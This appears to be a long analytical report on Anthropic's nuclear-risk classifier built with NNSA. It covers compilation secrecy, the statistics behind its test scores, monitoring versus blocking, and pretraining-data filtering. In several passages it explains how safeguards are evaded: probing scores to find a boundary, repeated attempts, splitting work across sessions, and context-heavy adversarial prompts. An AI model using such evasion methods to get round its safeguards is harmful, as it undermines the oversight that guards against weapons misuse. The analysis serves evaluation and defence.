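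- **Keep the boundary broad.** If the dangerous detail lies at 0.62 and the classifier flags everything above 0.4, ten answers will locate 0.4. The margin has to vary from one subject to another, or a person who worked it out once could subtract it everywhere.

A thief who copied the classifier could ask it unlimited questions and see every score, so only a broad boundary would still offer protection. NNSA therefore has good reason to assume that outsiders will eventually work out where any boundary it helps to draw lies.

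### The *Progressive* case

The best-known dispute over nuclear secrets assembled from open sources began in February 1979. Morland had written an article for *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance and had taken only a few undergraduate science courses, but he had spent about six months visiting weapons plants and interviewing people with DOE's permission. The magazine sent DOE the article and asked it to check the technical accuracy.

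Any direct answer would have told the magazine whether Morland was right. DOE replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government revealed part of the answer by suing. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that the government had in effect acknowledged that Morland's design was largely correct, which nobody could have established from unclassified sources.

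In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the government argued that it could censor even public information if someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something dangerous. Judge Warren granted a preliminary injunction against Morland's article. He found that some of its concepts were not public, so his decision did not depend on compilation alone. He also gave weight to the expertise Morland had needed to tell relevant information from irrelevant information. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner.

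This reasoning applies closely to an indicator list. Even if every item came from a textbook, the list would give a reader some of the judgment about what matters that Morland had to develop for himself.

The injunction also limited what the magazine's staff could say about other people's work. Erwin Knoll, the editor, told Minnesota Public Radio (1979) that he could not confirm or deny other published material if doing so would give a clue to the article's contents. Meanwhile, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* sent a reporter to public libraries to see what he could find.

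The magazine returned to court in June with the *Sentinel*'s articles and other publications as evidence that the secret was already public. Warren rejected the argument in his second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). He considered the articles speculative and relied on an earlier court's distinction between a reporter's guess and a statement by an official in a position to know. NNSA's corrections to Anthropic's labels have the authority of such a statement, so they need more care than an outside expert's opinion on the same conversations.

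In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby and had worked out a design of his own. The government then dropped the case. According to the press report *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, its lawyers asked the court to keep protecting their secret filings, some of which they called more sensitive than Morland's article. To show why the article was dangerous, the government had written down things that Morland did not know. NNSA would run the same risk if it explained its labels to Anthropic.

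The case is a weak legal precedent for classification by compilation, because one district judge made a preliminary decision on written statements and no appeals court ruled on it. The Harvard Crimson's *At Last*, an editorial from that September, argued that the supposed secrets had been available all along in libraries, scientific journals and an encyclopedia. The case is better evidence that secrecy can do little once enough material is public. Two amateurs had reached designs that the government wanted to suppress, and Hansen had not seen Morland's. Keeping an indicator list secret can therefore slow a capable person but probably won't stop them.

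A language model can now do much of the searching and combining that took Morland months. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which leading AI companies share safety practices, raises this concern about civilian nuclear sites in its *Research Update* (2026). It suggests that openness about these sites may have posed less risk when people had to request information and put it together by hand. For the classifier, this means a conversation can become concerning even when each answer is harmless on its own, as in classification by compilation.

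### Who can check the list

Oliver Stephenson, an AI specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, has pointed out that because of the secrecy, outsiders have to put a lot of trust in whoever decides what goes on the list. They can't see whether it leaves out something dangerous or covers far too much.

NNSA has a reason to make the list too broad, because the agency would be responsible if an indicator revealed a secret, while false alarms burden Anthropic's reviewers and users whose legitimate conversations the system flags. Anthropic has an incentive to push back, but its staff can't tell an overly broad item from a necessary one without the knowledge that NNSA must withhold.

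The Department of Energy's own controls can help keep secrets off the list, but they don't establish whether the list catches dangerous conversations. Under the department's *Identifying Classified Information* (2014), its Office of Classification approves the guidance on what is secret, with NNSA's agreement for information in NNSA's field. The Deputy Secretary of Energy settles disagreements between the two, and the department evaluates its own classification programs.

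The public has few ways to intervene. DOE once had an Openness Advisory Panel, but it ended in 2006 when the Secretary of Energy abolished its parent advisory board, according to the Federal Register notice of DOE's 2018 classification rule. The board returned in 2010 without the panel. Under eCFR's *Introduction*, anyone may still write to the Office of Classification with a question about its policies, and the office tries to answer within 60 days, but this gives no one a right to see the indicators.

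Independent researchers could still check part of the result without access to secrets. If Anthropic gave them access to the classifier, they could run ordinary coursework, medical questions and policy debates through it and count the false alarms. They could also write their own indicators from public literature, build a second classifier and see where the two disagree. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed developing tests that need no classified information, though its work concerns theft and sabotage at civilian facilities. Such tests would reveal an overly broad list much more reliably than a list with gaps, because researchers without clearances would not know which secrets to look for.

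Finding the gaps would take people who have clearances but don't work for NNSA or Anthropic. Warren suggested something similar in 1979, after the Federation of American Scientists urged both sides to settle out of court. He offered to appoint five mediators with the necessary clearances: two senior weapons scientists, two media representatives, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. They would have had ten days to work on the disputed passages. The two sides did not agree, and he issued the injunction.

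A similar panel could compare the indicators with the secrets they are meant to cover, write its own test conversations, and count how many the classifier misses. It could then publish the detection rate, rounded to the nearest ten percent. With only eleven possible results from 0% to 100%, the published rate would carry at most about 3.5 bits of information and would not reveal which conversations the classifier had missed.

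## How the classifier was built and what its test scores show

Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned NNSA's nuclear risk indicators into a classifier that can label conversations in real time. In August 2025 the company reported that, in what it called preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning test conversations, flagged none of the benign ones, and labeled 96.2% of the whole set correctly. The scores are good, but they come from a few hundred invented prompts, most of them probably concerning, whereas concerning conversations are rare on the live service.

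### The development cycle

FedScoop reported that the teams tested the classifier on more than 300 invented conversations, or synthetic prompts, each labeled in advance as concerning or benign. After each run, NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched those labels, and the teams adjusted the classifier to improve its precision.

Synthetic prompts contain no users' words, and Anthropic could write them from material that NNSA had already cleared for sharing, so both partners could keep their own information confidential. They also save a lot of reading. If one nuclear conversation in 10,000 were concerning, a rate assumed here for illustration, someone would have to read about two million real conversations to find 200 concerning ones. However, whoever writes a synthetic prompt has to guess how a weapons builder would write.

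NNSA seems to have reviewed Anthropic's labels rather than grading independently. Anthropic wrote that it shared the results and that NNSA validated them. Reviewers who see the expected label and the classifier's score before forming an opinion tend to accept both in borderline cases. Anthropic did not say whether NNSA's staff saw the labels and scores first.

The company has not published the classifier's architecture, the score threshold for a flag, or the test set. Such caution is normal in this field. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, releases its own material on nuclear threats only after expert review, according to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*.

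Developers commonly turn a written list into a classifier in one of two ways. They can give a language model the list as instructions and ask it to score each conversation. Or they can generate many examples from written rules and train a model on them, as Anthropic did for a separate set of safeguards described in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The 300 prompts could have been used only for testing under the first method, while some may also have been used for training under the second. Axios reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to "train and test" the classifier, but Anthropic's own account mentions only testing.

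It is also unclear whether the classifier reads Claude's answers or only the user's questions, because Anthropic refers variously to queries, prompts, exchanges and conversations. The difference can matter a lot, since successful attempts to get past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers fell by more than half when Anthropic changed them to read questions and answers together.

### Working out the makeup of the test

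Anthropic did not say how many of the prompts were concerning, but the three scores are enough for an estimate. Let p be the share of concerning prompts. The classifier made no errors on benign prompts, so every error was a miss, and it missed 5.2% of the concerning ones:

overall accuracy = 1 − 0.052p = 0.962

p = 0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.73

In a set of 300 prompts, about 219 would have been concerning and 81 benign, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the concerning ones. These counts are inferred from rounded percentages, and with rounding alone, the concerning share could be between 71% and 75%. The calculation also assumes that all three scores came from one run on the same prompts.

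The number of misses must be a whole number, which rules out some set sizes. A set of exactly 300 prompts, for example, cannot give both published percentages. The smallest set above 300 that fits both has 312 prompts and 12 misses, for instance with 231 concerning prompts and 81 benign ones. Somewhat larger sets also fit, but any set of up to 350 prompts would have contained fewer than 100 benign ones.

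The 96.2% accuracy depends on this mix. With the same error rates and equal numbers of concerning and benign prompts, the classifier would have scored 97.4%. A useless program that flagged everything would have scored 73% on Anthropic's set, and one that flagged nothing would score 99.99% on traffic in which one conversation in 10,000 was concerning. The detection rate and the false-positive rate are more informative than accuracy, but the test measured the first much better than the second.

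### How much zero false positives can prove

A classifier can make no errors on 81 benign prompts and still make some on the next thousand. If its true false-positive rate is f, its chance of getting all 81 right is (1 − f)⁸¹. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − f)⁸¹ = 0.05

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 3.6%

So the perfect score is compatible with a classifier that wrongly flags about one benign conversation in 28. Dividing three by the number of error-free cases gives a rough estimate of this upper limit, here 3.7%. Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 benign prompts without an error to show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1%, and about 30,000 to show that it was below 0.01%.

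The detection rate is more certain because most of the prompts were concerning. If the classifier missed 12 of 231 concerning prompts, the 95% range for its detection rate runs from about 91% to 97%.

Both calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but prompts that a team generates from a limited number of examples may be very similar. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns about this kind of correlation and about applying large-sample statistics to small AI test sets. If the 81 benign prompts were about 20 ideas in four wordings each, and the classifier always treated the four wordings alike, Anthropic would have had only about 20 independent cases. The upper limit on the false-positive rate would then rise from 3.6% to about 14%.

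Reusing prompts between rounds could weaken the result further. If an early version wrongly flagged three of the 81 benign prompts and the team changed it until those three passed, the next run would show zero false positives partly because the team had already seen the prompts. Anthropic did not say whether it wrote new prompts for the final score. Setting aside a third of the set for the final test would make the score fairer, but with only 27 benign prompts, the upper limit on the false-positive rate would be about 10.5% even if none were wrongly flagged.

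*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Anthropic published benchmark accuracy. The 3.6% limit is an attempt to estimate generalized accuracy, but it covers only benign prompts like those Anthropic wrote, not kinds of benign prompts that nobody at the company thought of.

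Anthropic went further, writing that the results suggested the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The classifier flagged none of the 81 harmless test prompts. If those prompts resembled such discussions, frequent false alarms are unlikely, but occasional ones are still possible. The classifier later flagged some harmless conversations in live use.

### Precision when concerning conversations are rare

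The classifier's precision is the probability that a conversation it flags is truly concerning. By Bayes' rule, this depends partly on the base rate, the share of all conversations that are concerning, which Anthropic has not published. As an illustration, if users held a million nuclear-related conversations and 100 of them were concerning, a classifier with a detection rate of 94.8% would catch about 95 of the 100. Any false alarms would come from the other 999,900.

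| Assumed false-positive rate | False alarms | Correct catches | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 95 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 3.6% | 36,000 | 95 | 0.3% |

The published test results are consistent with every row of the table. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, catching all 100 concerning conversations would raise the classifier's precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 49%, even with no improvement in detection.

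Anthropic's other classifiers give some idea of what rates are achievable. The first version of the Constitutional Classifiers raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the second version had a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But most ordinary traffic has nothing to do with weapons and is easy to clear. The million conversations in the example are all about nuclear subjects, so a similar classifier would probably do worse on them.

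*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows how strongly the choice of harmless cases affects precision. It tested systems meant to detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One detector ranked attacks above other cases fairly well, scoring 0.879 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when 2% of cases were attacks, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one, a precision of 7.6%. Its precision was 11.7% if the other cases were all plainly benign, and 3.9% if they were all hard to tell from attacks. At an attack rate of 0.1%, the researchers calculated a precision of 0.4%.

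The nuclear classifier looks much better if one assumes that concerning conversations are common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that try to predict unethical actions by AI models, reports precision at a base rate of 8%. It counts a monitor as informative if the monitor catches at least three quarters of the bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are right. At that base rate, Anthropic's classifier would come very close to 70% precision even with a false-positive rate of 3.6%. With the same error rates but only one concerning conversation in 10,000, its precision would be 0.3%.

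A classifier with low precision can still be useful. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, reviewers would have about 1,100 conversations to examine instead of a million, and those would include nearly all the concerning ones. Whether the false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a conversation is flagged. If it gets a second look, a false alarm takes up some reviewing time and intrudes somewhat on the user's privacy. If Claude refused to answer, about a thousand people with legitimate questions would get no answer.

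### What the test prompts leave out

Anthropic built the classifier from NNSA's list of indicators and tested it on prompts that came from NNSA's examples of the same concerns. If the agency left a dangerous subject off the list, both the classifier and the test prompts would probably omit it, and the score would not fall. The test mainly measures how accurately the classifier applies the list. If the list covered only 80% of the conversations that should worry NNSA, and the classifier detected 94.8% of those, it would detect about 76% overall, plus any it caught outside the list.

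A classifier can also have a high average detection rate while failing completely on one subject. If the list had 20 topics and the concerning prompts were spread evenly among them, a classifier that caught every such prompt on 19 topics and missed every one on the twentieth would have a detection rate of 95%, almost exactly the published figure. That gap would be serious if the missed topic was the one a weapons builder needed. NNSA could check the misses for such a pattern, and perhaps it did, but readers can't tell from the published scores whether the misses were scattered or concentrated.

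Anthropic has acknowledged that its synthetic prompts were clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, while real conversations often fall into gray areas. A classifier can perform very differently on the two. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audited a system that looks for malicious instructions hidden in text. The detector caught 99.9% of the malicious examples labeled synthetic but only 86.2% of the original ones. Its false-positive rate ranged from 3.2% on benign texts placed inside a wrapper to 19.9% on original benign texts, and the average across all the examples described none of these groups well.

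That audit covered a different kind of detector, so its numbers do not apply to Anthropic's, but it does make the nuclear classifier's score hard to extrapolate from. Prompts written to be concerning tend to have an obvious purpose, while an engineer who wants help with a weapon has good reason to phrase the request as an ordinary engineering question.

The published test also didn't include anyone trying to avoid detection. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared safety classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public test collections and 145 new prompts the researchers wrote. The classifier that did best on the public prompts was 91.0% accurate on those but 33.8% accurate on the new ones, which relied more on context and less on openly harmful wording.

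Repeated attempts also improve a person's chances against a system that blocks answers. If each attempt had an independent 5.2% chance of slipping past, 13 attempts would give an even chance that at least one succeeded. If the classifier instead flags conversations for review, repeated attempts make the person easier to catch, because 13 attempts would almost certainly trigger several flags, and a reviewer who connected them would see the pattern. These estimates fail if the person finds a wording that the classifier misses every time, and a test made of single prompts from cooperative authors will not show how easy such a wording is to find.

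### What a stronger test would contain

A test needs a target that the classifier could fail to meet. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, Britain's AI Security Institute recommends that developers first state what a safeguard must achieve and which threat actors it must stop. For the nuclear classifier, the target might be to flag at least 90% of the conversations on each listed topic in which a trained engineer seeks help with a weapon, and no more than one in 1,000 ordinary nuclear conversations. Anthropic has not published such a target, so readers have to judge whether 94.8% is enough.

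The number of prompts needed is manageable. If the classifier caught all 29 of 29 independent prompts on a topic, that would show, at 95% confidence, that its detection rate on that topic was above 90%. Covering 20 topics would take 580 concerning prompts, plus about 3,000 benign ones to test the false-positive target. Researchers have already run larger tests on other forms of misuse. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) used 6,282 records of AI agents at work, 3,454 of them without harmful content. If a detector had raised no alarms on those 3,454, that would have shown, at the same confidence level, that its false-positive rate was below about 0.09%. The researchers also set the detectors' thresholds on separate data and kept related conversations together when they divided the data, so that near-copies of a test item could not appear in the training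 data.

It would be harder to get test prompts that are independent of Anthropic's prompt writers. Weapons specialists who had not seen the indicator list could write the concerning prompts, based on their own idea of how a weapons program would use Claude. Teachers, doctors and reactor engineers could write the benign ones, including questions that sound alarming but have an ordinary purpose. A third party could then keep the prompts hidden from the developers. NIST (2026) has started a similar program, in which it tests volunteers' AI models on data the developers haven't seen.

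For the most sensitive prompts, NNSA could run a copy of the classifier inside its own Top Secret environment, as it did with Claude. The specialists could then write prompts freely, and the agency would send back only the number of misses. This would also test whether a classifier built from a shareable list catches questions too sensitive to share. Neither partner has said whether NNSA did this.

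The test should include people who are paid to defeat the classifier and know how it works. Anthropic reported that more than 1,700 hours of such testing on its Constitutional Classifiers++, with 198,000 attempts, found one high-risk vulnerability. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave government testers of its other safeguards direct access to classifier scores, along with design details and lists of prohibited requests. That access helped them concentrate on likely weaknesses. The nuclear classifier's scores would help someone trace the boundary NNSA drew, so the testers would need to be people the agency trusts.

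Without revealing any prompts, Anthropic could publish the number of concerning and benign cases, the misses and false alarms, the hours testers spent trying to defeat the system, and the precision at several assumed base rates. The AI Security Institute advises developers to reassess their safeguards regularly because people find new ways around them. Repeating the test with new prompts would show whether the classifier still worked after Claude and its users had changed.

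## The classifier on live conversations

The nuclear classifier was already running on real conversations when Anthropic announced it in August 2025. Anthropic called it an experimental addition to its safeguards that monitored "a percentage of Claude traffic". The company did not disclose the percentage or say which models and products the classifier covered.

How Anthropic picks the conversations may matter more than how many it picks. Suppose it monitors 10% of traffic, a figure assumed here, and the classifier detects 94.8% of concerning conversations, as it did in testing. If Anthropic samples individual conversations at random, each concerning one has about a 9.5% chance of a flag. For someone who holds 30 of them, the chance of at least one flag is:

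1 − (1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 95%

If Anthropic instead picks 10% of accounts and monitors everything they do, nine out of ten weapons builders will never be reviewed, however long they continue. Thirty conversations is a plausible guess, since people who want a model's help with such weapons will probably need dozens of queries over weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

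### Monitoring and blocking

A monitor flags a conversation for later review, while a blocker stops Claude from answering. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), monitoring can be more accurate because no user is waiting for the result and the company can use more computing per conversation, but it can't intervene right away. The user may already have the answer when a reviewer sees the flag.

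Some journalists described the nuclear classifier as a tool for blocking conversations. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) reported that it "can block" concerning conversations, such as those about building nuclear reactors. Exchange Monitor wrote that Anthropic was developing a way to block such conversations. FedScoop described a tool that flags conversations, sometimes wrongly.

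Anthropic's own text supports FedScoop's account. The company wrote that the classifier identifies, flags and monitors, but never wrote that it stops an answer. Semafor's example is also doubtful, because NNSA intended its indicators not to flag discussions of nuclear energy.

The classifier doesn't seem to have been blocking Claude's answers when Anthropic's red-teamers set it off. They didn't know it was there, and they would have been more likely to notice it if it had been cutting answers off. Readers could easily assume otherwise, because Anthropic worried that an overcautious system might refuse nuclear coursework, which is a concern about blocking. The company also wrote that the classifier works in real time, which is fast enough to trigger a block.

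Claude can still refuse on its own, so a flag doesn't show that the user got any help.

### From a flag to a decision

Anthropic has described only one group of false alarms from live use. The classifier flagged some conversations that were just about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. Anthropic did not name the events, but they were probably the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

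Suppose one of those users asks Claude how close a country is to having a bomb and what the attacks destroyed. The classifier labels the conversation as concerning. The conversation then goes through hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes flagged conversations and assesses the summaries together. In the real cases, this second step correctly identified the conversations as harmless discussions of current events. Anthropic did not say whether a person or a model made the final decision.

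A single conversation doesn't provide enough context to settle such a case. Suppose the classifier normally raises 20 flags a week and raises 200 in the week of an attack. The number of people trying to build a bomb is very unlikely to grow tenfold in a week, so about 180 of the flags were probably prompted by the news. Someone with all 200 summaries can see this quickly, but it can't be seen from one conversation about a nuclear program.

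Conversations that look innocent can also become suspicious when read together. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group split its work across many sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. In another case, a buyer in Russia used Claude to obtain goods for military customers, and each request for a price quote or a tender document looked mundane.

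Anthropic has to compare many users in the same week to recognize a news event, but it has to follow one user over a long period to recognize a project split across conversations. The company has not explained how it groups nuclear conversations, and an account doesn't always represent one person. One account that Anthropic investigated in 2026 belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Another operation hid its conversations by using a service that retained no data, which would leave a later reviewer nothing to summarize.

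The second step, summarization, can also clear a conversation it should not. In the earlier example of a million nuclear conversations, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produced 1,000 false alarms alongside 95 correct catches. If summarization then cleared 95% of the false alarms but also 10% of the correct catches, 50 false alarms and about 86 real cases would remain. The share of flags that were correct would rise from 9% to 63%, while the detection rate would fall from 94.8% to about 85%. That would be a good trade for the reviewers, but Anthropic has published neither error rate for summarization. The risk of clearing a real case is probably greatest during a news event, when one could be among hundreds of harmless conversations on the same subject.

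When Anthropic's investigators find other kinds of misuse, they ban the accounts, use what they learned to improve the safeguards and, where appropriate, tell the authorities or other companies. They would presumably handle a confirmed nuclear case the same way, but the company has not reported one.

### What the classifier caught

In the only correct catches Anthropic has described, the nuclear classifier flagged prompts from the company's own red-teamers as potentially harmful. The red-teamers were doing routine adversarial testing with deliberately concerning prompts and did not know the classifier was running.

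This was a fairer test than the synthetic prompts in one respect, because the red-teamers were not writing for this classifier. It also showed that the system worked on the live service. But neither the red-teamers' prompts nor the synthetic ones were written to sound harmless. Anthropic did not say how many nuclear prompts the red-teamers sent, so the classifier could have caught three out of three or three out of thirty. The company could work out the true figure by asking its red-teamers which prompts they wrote and checking which of those fell within the monitored traffic.

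Anthropic wrote that the classifier "proved its value" by catching concerning content. That is a fair description of its detection of test prompts, but Anthropic has not published a count of users caught seeking a nuclear weapon, so the statement is not evidence that the classifier has caught any.

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers seven areas, including biological misuse and conventional weapons, but not nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence that there were no nuclear cases. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel examples instead of listing everything it found, and it might withhold a nuclear case if the government asked. Still, real attempts are probably so rare that a working monitor on part of the traffic could easily go a year without detecting one.

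### Nuclear coverage on current models

Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with Claude Opus 4. They nominally addressed all CBRN weapons. The most important part was a set of real-time classifiers that block dangerous answers, but at first these covered only biological weapons. Anthropic was considering whether to extend them to some of the other threats.

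By 2026 Anthropic had extended its classifiers to chemical weapons. In the June system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) mentioned blocking classifiers for harmful chemical and biological uses on all recent frontier models. It added new ones for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry more broadly, for attempts to copy Claude's abilities into another model, and for work that would speed up frontier AI development. When one of the new classifiers triggers in the Claude app, an older Claude Opus model answers instead and the app tells the user.

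Later announcements suggest the same thing. In September, Anthropic said Fable 5.1 would not perform certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, mentions strong safeguards in the same two fields. Neither description names nuclear weapons.

The closest candidate is a set of classifiers that Anthropic launched shortly before its September misuse report. They detect and block traffic related to "high-yield explosives and weapons development". That phrase appears in a discussion of conventional weapons, though taken literally it could include a nuclear bomb.

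| Safeguard | What it does | Nuclear coverage, as Anthropic describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Prohibits catastrophic misuse | Yes, under CBRN |
| Refusal training | Teaches Claude to decline harmful requests | Implied, but the examples are chemical and biological |
| ASL-3 blocking classifiers | Stop dangerous answers in real time | Biological weapons in May 2025, chemical and biological in 2026 |
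| Additional classifiers on Fable 5 | Block a request or pass it to an older model | Not mentioned |
| Explosives and weapons classifiers | Detect and block related traffic | Unclear |
| Nuclear classifier | Flags conversations for review | Yes, on an undisclosed share of traffic in 2025 |

The blocking classifiers on current models thus seem to be mainly for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Protection against nuclear requests would then depend on Claude's own refusals and whatever monitoring continues. Anthropic also pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for techniques that reliably get past its real-time CBRN defenses, but this does little to reduce nuclear risk if the blocking classifiers don't cover it.

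Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report that it concentrated on chemical and biological weapons because knowledge can speed up their development much more than that of radiological and nuclear weapons, for which the main obstacle is access to materials. It added that it was working closely with DOE to model nuclear risks properly. Its next risk report, in August, again discussed chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on that report.

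The difficulty of obtaining nuclear material also makes monitoring more defensible for nuclear weapons than for some other threats. Someone who still has to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium has years of work ahead, so a flag that reaches a reviewer a day late can still lead to an investigation in time. This argument is much weaker for a government that already has the material and needs only the engineering, because banning its engineers' accounts doesn't undo what they have already learned from the model.

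Anthropic may no longer give monitoring much attention. The 2025 safeguards plan included monitoring after the fact as a backstop to the blocking classifiers. By February 2026, Anthropic had "de-emphasized" such monitoring for chemical and biological weapons because it had not found it "actionable enough to prioritize". A blocking classifier still covered those weapons. If the company drew the same conclusion about the nuclear monitor, Claude's refusals might be the only safeguard that acts on a nuclear request. It is unclear whether the monitor is still running, or on what share of traffic.

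A deployed safeguard may not cover every conversation. Anthropic's biological blocking classifiers did not run on contractor traffic for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### Who pays for a wrong flag

People who discuss nuclear subjects for a living are likely to get the most false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 benign nuclear conversations, a student who has 50 during a course has about a 5% chance of being flagged. A reactor engineer who has 20 every working day has about 5,000 a year and can expect about five flags. Reviewing conversations together helped in the Middle East case, but it could hurt the engineer, because five flags on one account may look like a pattern even if they result only from the engineer's normal work.

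As long as the classifier only monitors conversations, these users still get their answers, but a model, and perhaps an Anthropic employee, reads conversations the users did not expect anyone to examine. They probably never find out, so they can't explain what they were doing or report the error. The worst outcome would be a ban based on a misreading, though Anthropic has not reported any such case.

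Blocking would be worse for them, as Anthropic's biology safeguards show. The company tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) described an update that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. The company expected the update to help with everyday questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, which the safeguards had been catching.

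A nuclear blocker tuned as cautiously could interrupt a physician checking a patient's dose of a radioactive drug or a student working on a problem about chain reactions. The physician has other references and the student can ask a teacher, so most single refusals would be only a nuisance. But frequent refusals could make Claude useless to an engineer who relies on it all day for work. Anthropic lets vetted biologists and cybersecurity specialists apply for a model with looser safeguards, but it has not announced a similar program for nuclear engineers.

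Users notice blocking and complain about it, which helps the developer find errors. But blocking would have done the most harm in the one episode that Anthropic described. It would have denied answers to some people who asked about the Middle East just when the subject was in the news, and hierarchical summarization would have cleared them only afterwards.

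## Whether such a classifier could screen pretraining data

Monitoring and blocking both leave dangerous knowledge in the model. A developer could instead try to keep it out by removing documents about nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, the text a model first learns from. A classifier that recognizes concerning conversations seems suited to finding these documents.

Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has said that it used the nuclear classifier, or the indicators behind it, on training data. Anthropic described the classifier only as a monitor of Claude traffic. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites it as a safeguard on a finished model. The paper is about filtering training data and Rathi works at Anthropic, so Rathi and Radford had good reason to mention such a use if they knew of one and could discuss it. *Enhancing Model Safety through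 Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) came out two days before Anthropic announced the classifier. It describes the company's experiments with removing information about CBRN weapons from pretraining data but does not mention NNSA.

This silence is weak evidence, because Anthropic publishes little about its training data. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods" in general terms. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which scores the company's disclosures about Claude Opus 4, records that Anthropic named deduplication and classification but called the purpose and technique of each method proprietary. A researcher interviewed by Fortune (2025) said of the large AI companies, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." Outsiders can, however, assess whether such screening would work.

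### From conversations to documents

A pretraining filter has to predict what a model would learn from a document, whatever the author intended. The same paragraph may appear in a declassified history, a doctoral thesis and an extremist's manual, and a model can learn the same facts from all three. Screening documents is simpler than reviewing conversations in one respect, because there is no user whose intent has to be guessed.

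Rathi and Radford point out that their filter looks for text about a subject, though ideally it would look for text that improves a model's abilities in that subject. A general physics chapter may do more to help a model understand a weapons question than a news story about a missile test, even though only the news story mentions weapons. NNSA wrote its indicators to recognize conversations about weapons development, so a filter based on them would probably find text about that subject but miss other text that helps a model understand it.

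Long documents are also a problem. If one page in 900 pages of conference proceedings is sensitive, a filter that judges whole documents must either discard the other 899 pages or keep the sensitive one. Judging each page separately helps, but even short fragments can teach a model something. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from scattered French phrases in English documents.

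A pretraining corpus can contain billions of documents, so the cost of reading each one matters. Chen and colleagues got their most accurate classifier in preliminary tests from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller model. If the nuclear classifier is also a large model, it would be best used to label a sample of documents for training a small, cheap classifier. The small classifier would also have to work in many languages, since people have written about nuclear engineering in Russian, French and Chinese as well as English.

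The consequences of errors change too. A wrongly flagged conversation can be reviewed, and a wrongly blocked user can complain, but nobody complains when a filter wrongly removes a textbook from the training data. If the filter misses a dangerous document, the developer can't remove its effect on the trained model without retraining or using less reliable methods. Pretraining data is easier to screen in other ways, because the filter doesn't have to work in real time and few documents were written to evade it.

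User privacy would be much less of a problem, because most of the documents are public, but secrecy would be a bigger problem. NNSA could safely correct labels on invented conversations because nobody had published them. Labeling a real paper "concerning" comes close to the kind of remark that DOE's no-comment policy forbids. NNSA could label invented documents instead, but a filter that does well on those may do badly on real ones, as Anthropic found in its own study.

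### A filter in two stages

The usual way to save computing is to run a simple test on everything and a stronger one on what remains. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues built such a filter for biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats. The resulting blocklist had about 6,000 terms, according to a blog post of the same title by EleutherAI, the research group that led the work.

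The 91.58% of pretraining documents with fewer than two of these terms passed immediately. A small classifier, which the researchers had trained on 198,184 labeled documents, could then estimate whether each remaining document really contained the unwanted knowledge. This second stage used an estimated 0.83% as much computing as training the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors.

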